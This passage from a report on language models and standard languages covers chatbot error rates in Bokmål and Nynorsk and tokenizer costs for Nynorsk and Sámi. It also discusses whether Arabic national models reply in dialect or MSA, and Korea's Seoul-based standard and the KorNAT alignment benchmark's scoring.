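*Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025), from Norway's language council, Språkrådet, tested four chatbots that schools and public offices were using or might come to use: ChatGPT 4.5, Microsoft Copilot, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, and NorMistral. In April and May 2025, the testers asked for short non-fiction texts and short stories on subjects such as fisheries policy or a boy called Matias felling trees with his father and uncle. Each request ended with an instruction to write correct Bokmål or correct Nynorsk.

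Six staff members with long copy-editing experience marked the errors in 68,635 words of output. Two of them then reviewed everything and made the final decisions. They counted mistakes in punctuation, spelling and grammar, and the worst failures of logic or idiom. The table gives errors per 100 words.

| Chatbot | Bokmål, all errors | Nynorsk, all errors | Ratio | Bokmål, grammar only | Nynorsk, grammar only |
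|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.48 | 2.61 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

A rate of 2.3 means roughly one error in every other sentence. All four chatbots did significantly worse in Nynorsk, but Språkrådet was also unimpressed by the Bokmål and concluded that every text would need thorough editing before publication. Typical Nynorsk mistakes included Bokmål words, such as *dukkene* for "the dolls", and possessives in the wrong place. Texts in both standards contained phrases translated word for word from English.

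NorMistral's builders deliberately gave Nynorsk extra weight, and the model made the fewest grammatical errors in Nynorsk, about a third fewer than ChatGPT or Copilot. But it was also good at Bokmål, so its ratio of Nynorsk to Bokmål errors hardly differs from ChatGPT's. Training in Norway seems to have improved the model's Nynorsk without making its performance in the two standards more equal. NorMistral also wrote more clumsy or illogical sentences in Nynorsk than the other models, which lost it much of its lead.

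A chatbot can have a larger gap between its Nynorsk and Bokmål error rates than another and still write better Nynorsk. Copilot made about fifteen times as many grammatical errors in Nynorsk as in Bokmål, the most unequal result of the four, while Le Chat made only about three times as many. Yet Copilot's Nynorsk was clearly better than Le Chat's. Its ratio is so high because it made hardly any grammatical errors in Bokmål. For a pupil who needs a decent Nynorsk essay, the Nynorsk error rate matters more than the ratio.

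Språkrådet itself warned against relying too heavily on the ratios. The count of grammatical errors includes many cases where a chatbot switched between two permitted forms, such as *vere* and *vera*. This is not necessarily a serious mistake, and it inflates the Nynorsk total because Nynorsk has many such options that people really use. However, the reviewers put some problems with Nynorsk sentence structure in a looser category that they didn't count. Comma errors and bad logic, which are much the same in both standards, also pull the overall ratio towards one. It's hard to say whether the ratios overstate or understate the gap on balance, but a gap that appears in all four chatbots is unlikely to be an artefact of optional endings.

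The comparison between NorMistral and the commercial products is even weaker, because NorMistral wrote 13 texts in each standard instead of 20, needed slightly adapted instructions, and had much less tuning for conversation. Språkrådet found no basis for ranking it against ChatGPT and Copilot.

In an earlier test, from October 2024, ChatGPT made two to three formal errors (grammar, spelling and punctuation) per page of Bokmål and about eight per page of Nynorsk. Counted similarly, the 2025 figures are about three for Bokmål and five and a half for Nynorsk. These figures suggest that Nynorsk improved while Bokmål stayed about the same, if the two groups of reviewers were equally strict. Companies have replaced these models several times since, so the absolute error rates are probably lower now.

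In its report on 2025, Språkrådet concluded that it could not recommend chatbots for guiding schoolchildren's writing. It had also found that the common writing programs from Microsoft, Google and Apple fell far short of what the Education Act requires in both standards. It worried that pupils treat such software as an authority on good Norwegian. A chatbot that mixes Bokmål words into Nynorsk would teach that mixture to pupils who are still learning Nynorsk. Språkrådet also told public bodies to set aside extra resources for checking Nynorsk texts, which gives busy offices another reason to write in Bokmål.

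### Reading Nynorsk and writing it

*NorEval* tests understanding as well as writing, with 16 sets of tasks in Bokmål and eight in Nynorsk. Earlier collections had two or three in Nynorsk, or none. The researchers tested 19 open models. Most did better in Bokmål on questions of common sense, school-level knowledge and truthfulness, but the models tended to do better in Nynorsk on Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster, NRK.

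Samuel and colleagues used several of the same tests to compare NorMistral with Mistral-Nemo, the model it started from. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ from row to row.

| Test | Mistral-Nemo, Bokmål | Mistral-Nemo, Nynorsk | NorMistral, Bokmål | NorMistral, Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 39.5 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| Translating from English | 49.6 | 35.7 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
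| Common sense | 44.0 | 33.7 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| School-level knowledge | 74.4 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| NRK quiz | 47.4 | 47.2 | 63.7 | 71.9 |

The Norwegian training helped Nynorsk a good deal in three of the five rows. It barely changed the summaries, and it lowered scores on the school-level questions in both standards, most of all in Nynorsk. The researchers had no explanation for that drop, but the questions are adapted from an English test and the base model had learned mostly from English.

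Only the summaries allow a strict comparison between the standards, because the other tasks don't use the same texts in both. The gap was 10.1 points before the extra training and 9.4 after it. Samuel and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of Nynorsk, even after repetition. Part of it may come from the scoring, which rewards overlap with a human-written summary. A model that writes *vera* where the person wrote *vere* loses credit, even though both forms are correct.

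The higher quiz score in Nynorsk may only reflect easier questions. Random guessing would score 28 percent in Bokmål and 27 percent in Nynorsk, so the questions can't all be the same. Taken together, the scores give no clear sign that models have much trouble reading Nynorsk. They have trouble writing it, like the models that could follow European Portuguese but answered in Brazilian Portuguese.

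Some tuned models had trouble staying in Norwegian. *NorEval* reviewed 100 disappointing answers from these models and found that 23 percent had switched to another language, usually English, Swedish or Danish. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably stay in Norwegian more reliably. The paper recommends naming the written standard in the prompt.

The National Library of Norway tested Borealis on NorEval, on an English test and on its own suite. It describes the two largest Borealis models as especially good at Norwegian knowledge and grammar, while NorMistral does better on some Sámi and translation tasks and Gemma on several general measures. Training on the newspaper headlines and opening paragraphs brought slight improvements. But the Library summarizes these results for Norwegian as a whole, which is an odd choice for a model whose commission names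 Bokmål and Nynorsk separately. Because two thirds of NorEval is in Bokmål, a model's average could rise without any improvement in its Nynorsk.

### A surcharge on Nynorsk, a larger one on Sámi

Nynorsk also needs more tokens than Bokmål. The Library measured about 6.5 percent more tokens per word with Gemma 4's tokenizer, which Borealis 2 will use, and about 2.6 percent more with the Library's own tokenizer. Eliassen (2026), in *Dyrere å bruke KI på nynorsk enn bokmål*, reported these figures on 30 November, along with a study by the firm EcoDeco that found a surcharge of 2.7 to 5.2 percent for Nynorsk in several commercial models.

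The sums are small, and Javier de la Rosa, who leads the Library's work on language models, pointed out that the price of a particular question also depends on its words and on how many each standard needs. In Samuel and colleagues' measurements, Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer used 0.08 more tokens per word for Nynorsk than for Bokmål. That is about the same as the difference between African American English and standard English in Yang's tweet data, even though Nynorsk has a full set of schoolbooks and equal status in law and African American English has neither.

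A new tokenizer doesn't automatically close the gap between Bokmål and Nynorsk either. NorMistral's cut the number of tokens per word by almost a third in both standards, from 1.79 to 1.22 in Bokmål and from 1.87 to 1.28 in Nynorsk. Nynorsk still needed 4 to 5 percent more tokens per word than Bokmål.

The choice of tokenizer matters much more for North Sámi. Eliassen reported that the same texts took 2.46 tokens per word with Gemma 4's tokenizer and 1.35 with the Library's. That is 82 percent more tokens to process, and the context window holds about 45 percent less text, because Google designed its tokenizer with other languages in mind. The Library already uses its own tokenizer in a search model, Borealis Embed, and plans to use it in future models. Until then, the models it builds on Gemma keep Gemma's tokenizer.

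National training has made the most visible difference for Sámi. Mistral-Nemo scored 3.4 on translation from English into North Sámi. After further training on Norwegian and Sámi, the resulting model, NorMistral, scored 45.5, close to its score for Nynorsk, although Sámi made up only half a percent of its training text. Samuel and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because it comes from the only Sámi test they had. Still, commercial developers were unlikely to achieve even this for a language with 25,000 speakers.

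### What legal equality changed

Official status kept Nynorsk in use in newspapers, schoolbooks and public offices before anyone trained a model, so there was text to collect. It also gave testers a norm to mark errors against and led the government to include Nynorsk in its order to the Library. Without that status, Nynorsk would be just 4 percent of the Norwegian text, and a quality filter or a careless language identifier could easily have reduced that share.

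It didn't produce equal amounts of text, even from the state. The Library crawls public websites to measure how much state bodies use each standard, according to the national data catalogue data.norge.no, and text from such crawls is part of the Borealis 2 collection. Nynorsk makes up 9 percent of that text, while the Act sets a minimum of 25 percent. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the crawl includes old documents and long reports and the Act has exceptions, but such a wide gap suggests that much of the state falls short. Public bodies that met the minimum would also improve the next Borealis by adding Nynorsk text.

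The Act also doesn't settle which standard a model answers in. For Portuguese, researchers could write neutral prompts and see which variety the model used. That is nearly impossible in Norwegian, because a sentence of any length reveals its standard. The default that matters is whether someone who writes in Nynorsk gets a reply in Nynorsk, as she would if she wrote to a ministry. Every prompt in Språkrådet's test specified a standard, so even a low error rate doesn't show whether a model would do this. When someone asks in English for a text "in Norwegian", the prompt doesn't indicate a standard, and the model will probably use Bokmål because it dominates the training text.

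To make Borealis safer, the Library used prompt baking, which NbAiLab's *borealis-1b* describes. The developers write a system prompt, train a small add-on until the model behaves much the same without the prompt as it did with it, and then merge the add-on into the model at a quarter of its strength. They could do the same with an instruction to reply in the user's own standard. The model would then follow the Act's rule for letters even on a school laptop where nobody has given it that instruction.

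The rule doesn't cover the woman from Tromsø. The word counts for Borealis 2 have separate columns for sixteen languages and standards, including Old Norse, with 13 million words, and Ume Sámi, with 4,290, but none for a Norwegian dialect. If her messages reached the Library, a program would have to classify *æ veit ikkje* as Nynorsk, Bokmål, or a language she doesn't speak.

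## Arabic: an official standard that nobody grows up speaking

Arabic has one written standard, unlike Norwegian, which has two that anyone who knows either can read easily. Arabic dialects can differ from the standard and from each other as much as separate languages do. To ask a friend "How are you?", people say *izzayyak* in Cairo, *kīfak* in Beirut, *shlōnak* in Kuwait and *kīf dāyir* in Casablanca. The standard phrase, *kayfa ḥāluka*, suits a schoolbook or a formal speech but would sound stiff between friends.

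The official standard is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which descends from the classical language of the Quran and has official status in more than twenty countries. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024) cites a comparison in which Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. It also gives the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian, and the three versions have no word in common.

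### Diglossia

The American linguist Charles Ferguson described this arrangement in a 1959 article called "Diglossia". Arabic was one of his four main cases, along with Greek, Haitian Creole and Swiss German. A diglossic community uses a "high" variety for writing and formal speech and a "low" one for daily life. The high variety has the grammars, the dictionaries and the admired literature. People learn it through formal education, and nobody uses it for ordinary conversation.

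Nobody grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), whereas some Parisian children already spoke something close to standard French at home. A banker's children in Cairo speak Cairene at home and, like a farmer's children outside Baghdad, learn MSA at school.

Ferguson assigned news broadcasts and university lectures to the high variety, and family talk and radio soap operas to the low one. He put personal letters on the high side, but today many Arabs message their friends in dialect. Some use Latin letters, with numerals for sounds that English lacks, as in the Egyptian *7aga gameda* ("something great"). Chat messages therefore follow the customs of conversation, and by those customs a model that answers *izzayyak* in MSA is using the wrong variety.

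MSA still has an advantage over any dialect as a default voice, because a Moroccan and an Iraqi who went to school can both read an answer written in it, and neither has to accept the other's way of speaking. MSA comes about as close as any large language to the "voice from nowhere" that Lane and colleagues describe.

Whether a model that works best in MSA puts someone at a disadvantage depends on their schooling rather than their nationality. Robinson and colleagues point out that many people with little education are not proficient in MSA. Such a model therefore favors people who already have other advantages.

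### Four state-backed models and their training text

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority began ALLaM, a language model trained on a mixture of Arabic and English (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024, *ALLaM*). According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the text came to more than three trillion tokens, and 160 government organisations helped compile it. These organisations' documents were presumably almost all in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

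HUMAIN, the national AI company, took over the project in May 2025, as reported in Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. The state's investment fund owns HUMAIN, whose chatbot was supposed to understand a wide range of dialects, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*. HUMAIN commissioned its newest Arabic model, humain-m3, from the Chinese firm MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).

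The United Arab Emirates has two families of models. A university in Abu Dhabi and two companies built one of them, Jais 2, from scratch. The Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the model learned from 624 billion tokens of Arabic. A curated dialect collection supplied about 600 million of these, or roughly one in a thousand, spread over 17 varieties. Religious texts and their interpretations supplied 26 billion. The general web text must contain more dialect, but the team does not estimate how much.

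The Jais Team argues that most Arabic speakers understand Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) but prefer their own dialect, and that earlier general-purpose models largely did not account for this. Jais 3 followed in October, and Arafa (2026) introduced it in *Talking your language* as a tool "designed to master Arabic dialects".

The other Emirati family, Falcon, comes from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. In *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) trained the first Arabic version only on text originally written in Arabic. The same group trained its successor, described in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and multilingual material. They added many dialect sources so that the model would not lean "disproportionately toward formal MSA", but then filtered the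 text for coherence and good structure, which may have removed some of the dialect.

Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first version of Fanar, described in *Fanar* (2025). For the current version, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on about 120 billion more tokens of Arabic, English and code (*Fanar 2.0*, 2026). Much of this text came from an earlier collection that included dialect but had already been through several filters. One filter scored pages by how well a small model trained on Arabic Wikipedia could predict them, and removed those that were very hard to predict and some that were too simple. Arabic Wikipedia is written in MSA, so a page in Moroccan dialect could easily be scored as noise. Another kept educational material and removed about a fifth of what was left.

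The Fanar developers also wanted more formal Arabic, so they added machine-translated text for formal registers and technical vocabulary, which they considered scarce on the web. Later, they gave the model some exercises in understanding dialect. Abbas and colleagues do not report how much dialect survived the filters, so nobody can compare Fanar with Jais on this point.

### AL-QASIDA: able to write dialect but reluctant to

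Robinson and colleagues tested nine models in the dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. They separated four abilities: producing the right dialect, understanding it, writing it well, and translating between it and MSA. For the first, they combined the scores of two classifiers:

ADI2 = (how dialectal the text is) × (how likely it is to come from the right country)

Both parts range from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 0.8 for dialect and 0.5 for Egypt gets 0.4 overall. A reply in pure MSA gets 0, even if it is otherwise good.

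The researchers inserted travel phrases and sentences from encyclopedia text, tweets and song lyrics into instructions that native speakers had translated into each dialect. In a separate test, they asked in English for an answer in a particular dialect.

Nearly all the scores for dialect prompts were below 0.5. With English prompts, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so for only half the dialects. The scores rose and fell almost exactly with how dialectal the replies were, so a failed reply was usually in Modern Standard Arabic rather than in another country's dialect.

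The models understood dialect much better than they produced it, and they translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect. Two Egyptians and one Syrian also rated replies from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+. They found that both models usually did what the dialect prompt asked, but in fluent Arabic of the wrong variety. When the models did use dialect, they were not noticeably less fluent. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic.

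The models were worse at translating between MSA and a dialect than these results might suggest. On some tests, leaving the sentence unchanged would have scored higher than the model's translation.

Robinson and colleagues suspected that tuning after pretraining makes models avoid dialect, because the human-written examples used in tuning are mostly in MSA and often formal. The Command models fit this explanation. Before tuning, they matched the user's dialect better, but it was much harder to get a useful answer from them because they tended to repeat the prompt, followed instructions badly and wrote less fluently.

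Llama 3.1 fits this pattern less well, because its tuned and base versions were both among the three best at keeping to the user's dialect. So tuning doesn't always reduce the use of dialect. The comparison also treats all the tuning as one step, so it can't show whether example answers or preference ratings caused the reduction. The evidence on African American English suggested that both did.

Placing five example exchanges in the right dialect before the question was a simple remedy that worked fairly well, raising Command-R+'s scores for every kind of text.

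### What the national models write

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ADI2 score to evaluate two state-backed models, ALLaM-7B and the 9-billion-parameter version of the first Fanar. The table shows the results for prompts written in dialect, with and without an explicit request for a reply in that dialect.

| Dialect of the prompt | ALLaM, no request | ALLaM, asked for dialect | Fanar, no request | Fanar, asked for dialect |
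|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.158 |
| Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.028 |

ALLaM-7B, the Saudi model, got its lowest score in Saudi dialect, partly because classifiers confuse neighbouring varieties. If any Gulf dialect counts as correct, its score when asked to use dialect doubles to 0.387. Without that request it scores only 0.084, and human annotators rated those replies 4.4 out of 5 for MSA formality, so a Saudi who writes casually to the model will nearly always get a formal answer. Fanar's replies to Egyptians were rated even more formal, at 4.95.

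Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, tested the larger ALLaM through HUMAIN's public chatbot by submitting 23 prompts five times each. The chatbot often answered a question about the weather in Riyadh, written in the central Saudi dialect Najdi, with a weather summary in English. It answered a request for the news in Jeddah, written in the western Saudi dialect Hijazi, with a long bulletin in MSA. It often answered a greeting to a friend in Egyptian Arabic with a formal self-introduction.

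Nacar's scores are less useful than these examples. Three other language models acted as judges and gave the Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian replies full marks for dialect, even though these included a weather report in English. The paper also reports an overall dialect average of 4.21 out of 5, but no dialect in its breakdown averages more than about 3.8.

These are not the newest versions, and Jais 3 or humain-m3 may do better, but the problem was still present this summer. Researchers in Abu Dhabi built a test of conversations about Arab culture in 13 dialects, described in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026). They again found a striking gap between how well models understand a dialect and how well they reply in it, according to Emarat Al Youm's *من الإمارات.. أول معيار لاختبار فهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لـ 13 لهجة عربية* (2026).

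The models can often write in dialect when explicitly asked, as the columns for those requests show. Elozeiri and colleagues also got them to do so by adjusting their internal activity, much as other researchers did for African American English. ALLaM needed this adjustment only for the first 10 to 20 tokens, then stayed in dialect without it. The method worked less well for Fanar in Moroccan Arabic. Annotators found those replies more dialectal but less fluent and coherent, a loss that the automatic judge did not detect.

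### AraDiCE: the cost of asking in dialect

Researchers at the Qatari institute that builds Fanar published AraDiCE, a broader set of tests, in 2025. It includes existing questions translated by machine into Egyptian and Levantine (the dialect group of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine) and then corrected by people. Most questions have a fixed answer, so the scores mainly measure understanding.

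Abbas and colleagues ran newer models on it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to school and exam questions, and to questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Model | Exams, MSA | Exams, Egyptian | Exams, Levantine | Everyday tasks, Egyptian | Everyday tasks, Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 70.0 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 72.2 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 60.3 |
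| Fanar 27B | 74.7 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| Jais 2 70B | 79.0 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 66.2 | 62.8 |

All four models scored about 4 to 9 points lower on the exams in dialect than in MSA. The real gap may be smaller, because the MSA questions came with three worked examples and the dialect questions came with none. The models did better in Levantine than in Egyptian on the exams, but the reverse was true on everyday tasks. Each everyday question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50 percent, and none of the models scored far above that.

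Fanar scored higher than Gemma by 2.5 points on the MSA exams, 1.7 on the Egyptian version and 2.5 on the Levantine. Its extra training, which favoured formal Arabic, thus seems to have helped it read dialect as well. This is no reason to expect the same for writing, where the first Fanar's output was almost entirely formal.

Falcon-H1-Arabic's developers report an AraDiCE average that also includes questions about culture, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored in the mid-50s and the 34-billion one about 53, so the larger model was no better with dialects.

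### Models built to write a dialect

The most direct way to get a dialect voice is to tune a model on dialect answers. *Atlas-Chat* did this for Moroccan Arabic and *Nile-Chat* for Egyptian, and the Jais Team reused their data. The Moroccan set has 458,000 instructions and the Egyptian one 1.85 million, in both Arabic and Latin script. The developers drew on translation collections, the Moroccan and Egyptian Wikipedias, and Moroccan social media. They also machine-translated large sets of English instructions and answers.

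Some of this data will therefore teach a model to give an American chatbot's answers in Moroccan Arabic. AMÁLIA learned much of its European Portuguese in a similar way. But when a dialect has few written explanations of tax or medicine, translating them from another language is quicker than waiting for people to write them.

Jais 2's training included general instructions in only these two dialects. For the others, it included translation exercises, with prompts such as "How would a person from Riyadh say this?" These exercises teach a model to produce a dialect on request, but not to answer a casual question in the user's dialect.

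*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) describes a version of ALLaM-7B tuned on equal amounts of two Saudi dialects, Hijazi and Najdi. The researchers tested a tag that tells the model which dialect to write. They released neither the data nor the tuned model, so other people can't check how natural it sounds to people in Jeddah.

A national model isn't always the best starting point for its own country's dialect. Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026) adapted several open models to five dialects for a competition on writing dialect (*MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*). Their best Egyptian model started from Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, but their best Saudi model started from Aya, a multilingual model by the Canadian company Cohere. This fits ALLaM's scores above, which were highest for Egyptian and lowest for Saudi. A ministry that collects its own documents gets its country's facts and official prose, while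 Egyptian dialect is found in decades of films, songs and online chatter.

### Riyadh or Jeddah, Cairo or Upper Egypt

MSA spares developers the step that Haugen considered the most troublesome, selecting one group's variety over the others. Developers who want a model to "speak Saudi" still have to choose one. *Saudi ASWAT*, by Alharbi, Altamimi and colleagues, describes an ongoing effort to record speech in five regional varieties of Saudi Arabic and more than fifty local ones. Najdi is the dialect of the capital and the royal family's home region, and Hijazi is that of Jeddah and Mecca.

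The Jais Team lists "Saudi Arabic (Najdi)" among the dialects its model covers, but not Hijazi. The team's inventory of translation data includes Najdi sentences for testing but none for training. The team also lists only one dialect for Egypt and credits it with more than 100 million native speakers there, nearly the whole population. But *Habibi* (2026), a project on synthetic Arabic speech, lists Saidi, the Arabic of southern Egypt, as a separate variety.

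Tests also miss dialect differences within a country. Robinson and colleagues used everyday phrases from Riyadh to represent Saudi Arabia and from Cairo to represent Egypt, although their source also covers Jeddah and Aswan. The tweets and song lyrics they used are labelled only by country. A model that always wrote Cairene could get a perfect score for Egypt, and a user in Aswan couldn't tell from the score that it never writes in her dialect.

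She might prefer MSA to a Cairene default. MSA is about as far from Cairo's home speech as from hers, whereas with a Cairene default, people in Cairo would get their own dialect and she would have to adapt. Cairo's comedies already make a stock joke of Upper Egyptian speech. If schools and offices used a chatbot that spoke Cairene, they would give official approval to a dialect the film industry already uses. Moving away from the standard would then help most Egyptians but leave a minority with a new prestige dialect to learn.

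Ferguson expected something like this on a larger scale. He predicted that by about 2150 Arabic would slowly develop several regional standards, each based on a dialect mixed with a lot of MSA vocabulary, one of them probably on Cairo's. Language models could speed this up, because a model has to settle on some spelling and grammar whenever it writes in a dialect.

Money also affects which dialects get their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute released one for the Emirati dialect in October, and *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents it as a matter of culture as well as language. The Emirates has little more than a million citizens, while Sudan has around fifty million people and no institute with a comparable budget.

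### Dialect as access, the standard as common property

People who want models to use dialect argue mainly that it makes them accessible to more people. Someone who left school at ten may follow MSA on the news but be unable to ask a precise question in it, or be embarrassed to try. She needs to be able to ask in her own dialect and understand the answer. Robinson and colleagues add that formal MSA sounds unnatural in reply to an informal message, even to people who know MSA well.

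This argument is stronger for speech than for text. Arabs learn to read in MSA, and the dialects have no agreed spelling, so a person who struggles to read MSA may find written dialect no easier. A spoken answer in her dialect would help her much more.

Defenders of the standard reply that MSA belongs to all Arabs. It gives a reader in Rabat access to books from Baghdad and to more than a thousand years of older literature, and it is close to the language of the Quran. If every country wrote in its own dialect, they argue, people would gradually lose access to these works, and small countries would lose the most. Many also distrust the idea because of past supporters such as William Willcocks, a British irrigation engineer in occupied Egypt, who gave a lecture in 1893 urging Egyptians to write in their dialect. When the Moroccan businessman Noureddine Ayouch proposed in 2013 that schools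 teach young children in Moroccan Arabic, the historian Abdallah Laroui opposed him in a televised debate that much of the country followed.

The two sides disagree more about schools than about chatbots. Hardly anyone objects to friends texting each other in dialect, and a model that chats in dialect doesn't displace MSA. Defenders of MSA have more reason to worry about essays, news and official letters, where a model fluent in Egyptian could introduce dialect into writing that has been done only in MSA. Following Ferguson's division, a reasonable default would be for the model to answer casual messages in the user's dialect and write official letters in MSA.

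The hard cases are in between, such as explaining a prescription or a court summons. By custom these call for MSA, but misreading a dose would harm a patient more than explaining it in Moroccan would harm the standard. A model could give both versions, but to do that reliably it would have to translate well between MSA and the dialect, which was one of the things the models in AL-QASIDA did worst.

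## South Korea: the national majority as the target of alignment

Unlike Modern Standard Arabic, which nobody speaks at home, standard Korean is officially based on how a particular group of people speak. The first article of the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's standard-language regulation, *표준어 규정* (2017), defines it as, in principle, the modern Seoul speech widely used by *gyoyang inneun* people. The phrase is usually translated as "educated", but it also means cultured or refined.

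Korean researchers have also tried to identify the national values that a model should share. With government funding, they surveyed 6,174 people about current issues and built a test that scores a model by how many Koreans agree with its answers. The test covers opinions, not the language that the regulation governs, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### "Educated people" in Seoul

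Standard Korean has been based on the speech of Seoul for more than a century, but the description of its speakers has changed. Kim Ju-pil (2004), in *표준어 사정 기준과 표준어의 성격*, traces the definition to 1912, when the spelling rules for primary schools in Japanese-ruled Korea adopted the speech of the capital as the standard. In 1933 the Korean Language Society narrowed this to middle-class Seoul speech. The 1988 regulation replaced the middle class with educated people, and the institute that prepared the regulation said the new wording had not affected the rest of the revision.

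In 2006, 123 dialect speakers, including 60 rural pupils, petitioned the Constitutional Court against the definition of standard Korean. They argued that it violated their rights to equal treatment and the pursuit of happiness and made country people look uneducated, according to *Seoul Language Legally Taken as Standard Korean* (Park, 2009). The culture ministry replied that people would not fully understand public documents and textbooks written in dialects they didn't know.

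The Court ruled against the petitioners on 28 May 2009. Park reported that the Court had found the definition constitutional, but its ruling on the definition was narrower. Jang (2011), in *표준어 규범 영향 평가의 결과*, quotes the Court as saying that the definition has no legal effect by itself. It neither forbids nor requires anything, so it could hardly infringe anyone's rights.

A separate law gave the standard legal force by requiring public documents and textbooks to follow it, and the Court upheld that requirement. The majority found Seoul speech an acceptable basis for the standard, and considered the speech of educated people a reasonable criterion because people in Seoul don't all talk alike. Two of the nine justices dissented because they considered Seoul speech too narrow a basis for the language of every office and classroom.

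A company could argue, like the Court, that a chatbot's default voice forbids nothing, since nobody has to write the way a chatbot does. But the petitioners also objected to how the definition made them look, and that objection doesn't depend on legal force.

Many Korean linguists dislike the wording too. Min (2004), in *‘새로운 표준어 정책의 모색’에 대한 토론문*, called the reference to educated people inappropriate. When Jang and colleagues reviewed the standard for the National Institute of Korean Language, about a third of the experts they surveyed were unhappy with its general principles, and "educated" drew the most criticism. More than nine in ten of the experts accepted that the standard could change as dialect forms spread. The 3,000 members of the public in the same review were less willing to accept two forms as correct. Jang concluded that ordinary people treat the standard as a test of right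 and wrong, which is close to what the Milroys meant by standard language ideology.

The law also protects dialects, at least on paper. The *Framework Act on Korean Language* of 2005 makes preserving them a duty of the state and local governments. For years before the Act, critics had blamed a rigid standard for speeding up the dialects' decline. Kim Se-jung (2004) reported this criticism from inside the state's language institute in *표준어 정책에 대하여*.

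For their review, Jang's team also searched existing collections of Korean text for nonstandard forms and found very few, because editors had already polished the writing. This is a problem for anyone training a national model. The team recommended collecting more speech and unedited writing.

### KorNAT: turning a survey into a score

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *national alignment* for how well a model fits a particular country. This covers how well the model's answers match the general opinions of the country's people and their common knowledge. The benchmark has 4,000 questions about social values and 6,000 based on school subjects. A government-affiliated body reviewed and approved the data.

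To find topics for the values questions, the researchers took 1,644 keywords from a year of news and from monthly reports on social conflict. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions from news articles about each keyword. The questions include whether a court should give a drunk driver a shorter sentence because he is ill, and whether the army should respond if North Korea launches another missile. The researchers required the 34 people who revised the questions to be college graduates, to make sure they understood Korean values. The 1988 definition of standard Korean is similarly based on educated people.

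The December 2023 survey included adults with every level of schooling. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each question received about 219 answers. Lee and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, such as one asking whether they knew every type of grasshopper in the world.

The respondents were too young, too female and too concentrated around Seoul to represent the country, so the researchers weighted the answers:

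weight = (age and sex) × (number of answers from that group) × (education) × (region) × (income)

Most of these factors are a group's share of the population divided by its share of the survey. Someone from Seoul gets 0.72 for region, and someone from Jeju, an island off the south coast, gets 1.34. An answer from one of the 58 people earning over 100 million won a year counted 44 times as much as an answer from an otherwise identical person earning under 30 million. But the weighting barely changed the models' scores.

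A model chooses one of five options for each question, and its score is the weighted share of people who chose the same one. Lee and colleagues also report two variations of this score. One merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". The other keeps all five options, but if neither the agree side nor the disagree side has more than half of the answers, it gives full marks for "neutral" and nothing for any other answer.

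Suppose the question is whether the government should limit the deposits landlords take from tenants, and the public splits as follows (the percentages are invented).

| Model's answer | Share of the public | Five-option score | Three-option score | Neutral-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 14% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Disagree | 28% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Neutral | 12% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
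| Agree | 32% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Strongly agree | 14% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0 |

By the first two scores, the best answer is "agree", although fewer than half of people chose it or "strongly agree". A model that reproduced public opinion, agreeing 46 percent of the time, disagreeing 42 percent and staying neutral 12 percent, would average 0.40 on the three-option score, while a model that always agreed would average 0.46. A model scores highest by always siding with the larger camp, however small its lead.

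The neutral-adjusted score avoids this but has a sharp cutoff. If five people in a hundred moved from "neutral" to "agree", the agreeing side would have 51 percent. The score for "neutral" would then drop from full marks to 0.07, and "agree" would score 0.37.

Even with the options merged into three, about 29 percent of the questions had no majority answer. The highest possible three-option score across the benchmark is 0.626, so on average even a perfect model would give an answer that more than a third of the public had not chosen.

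### How the models did

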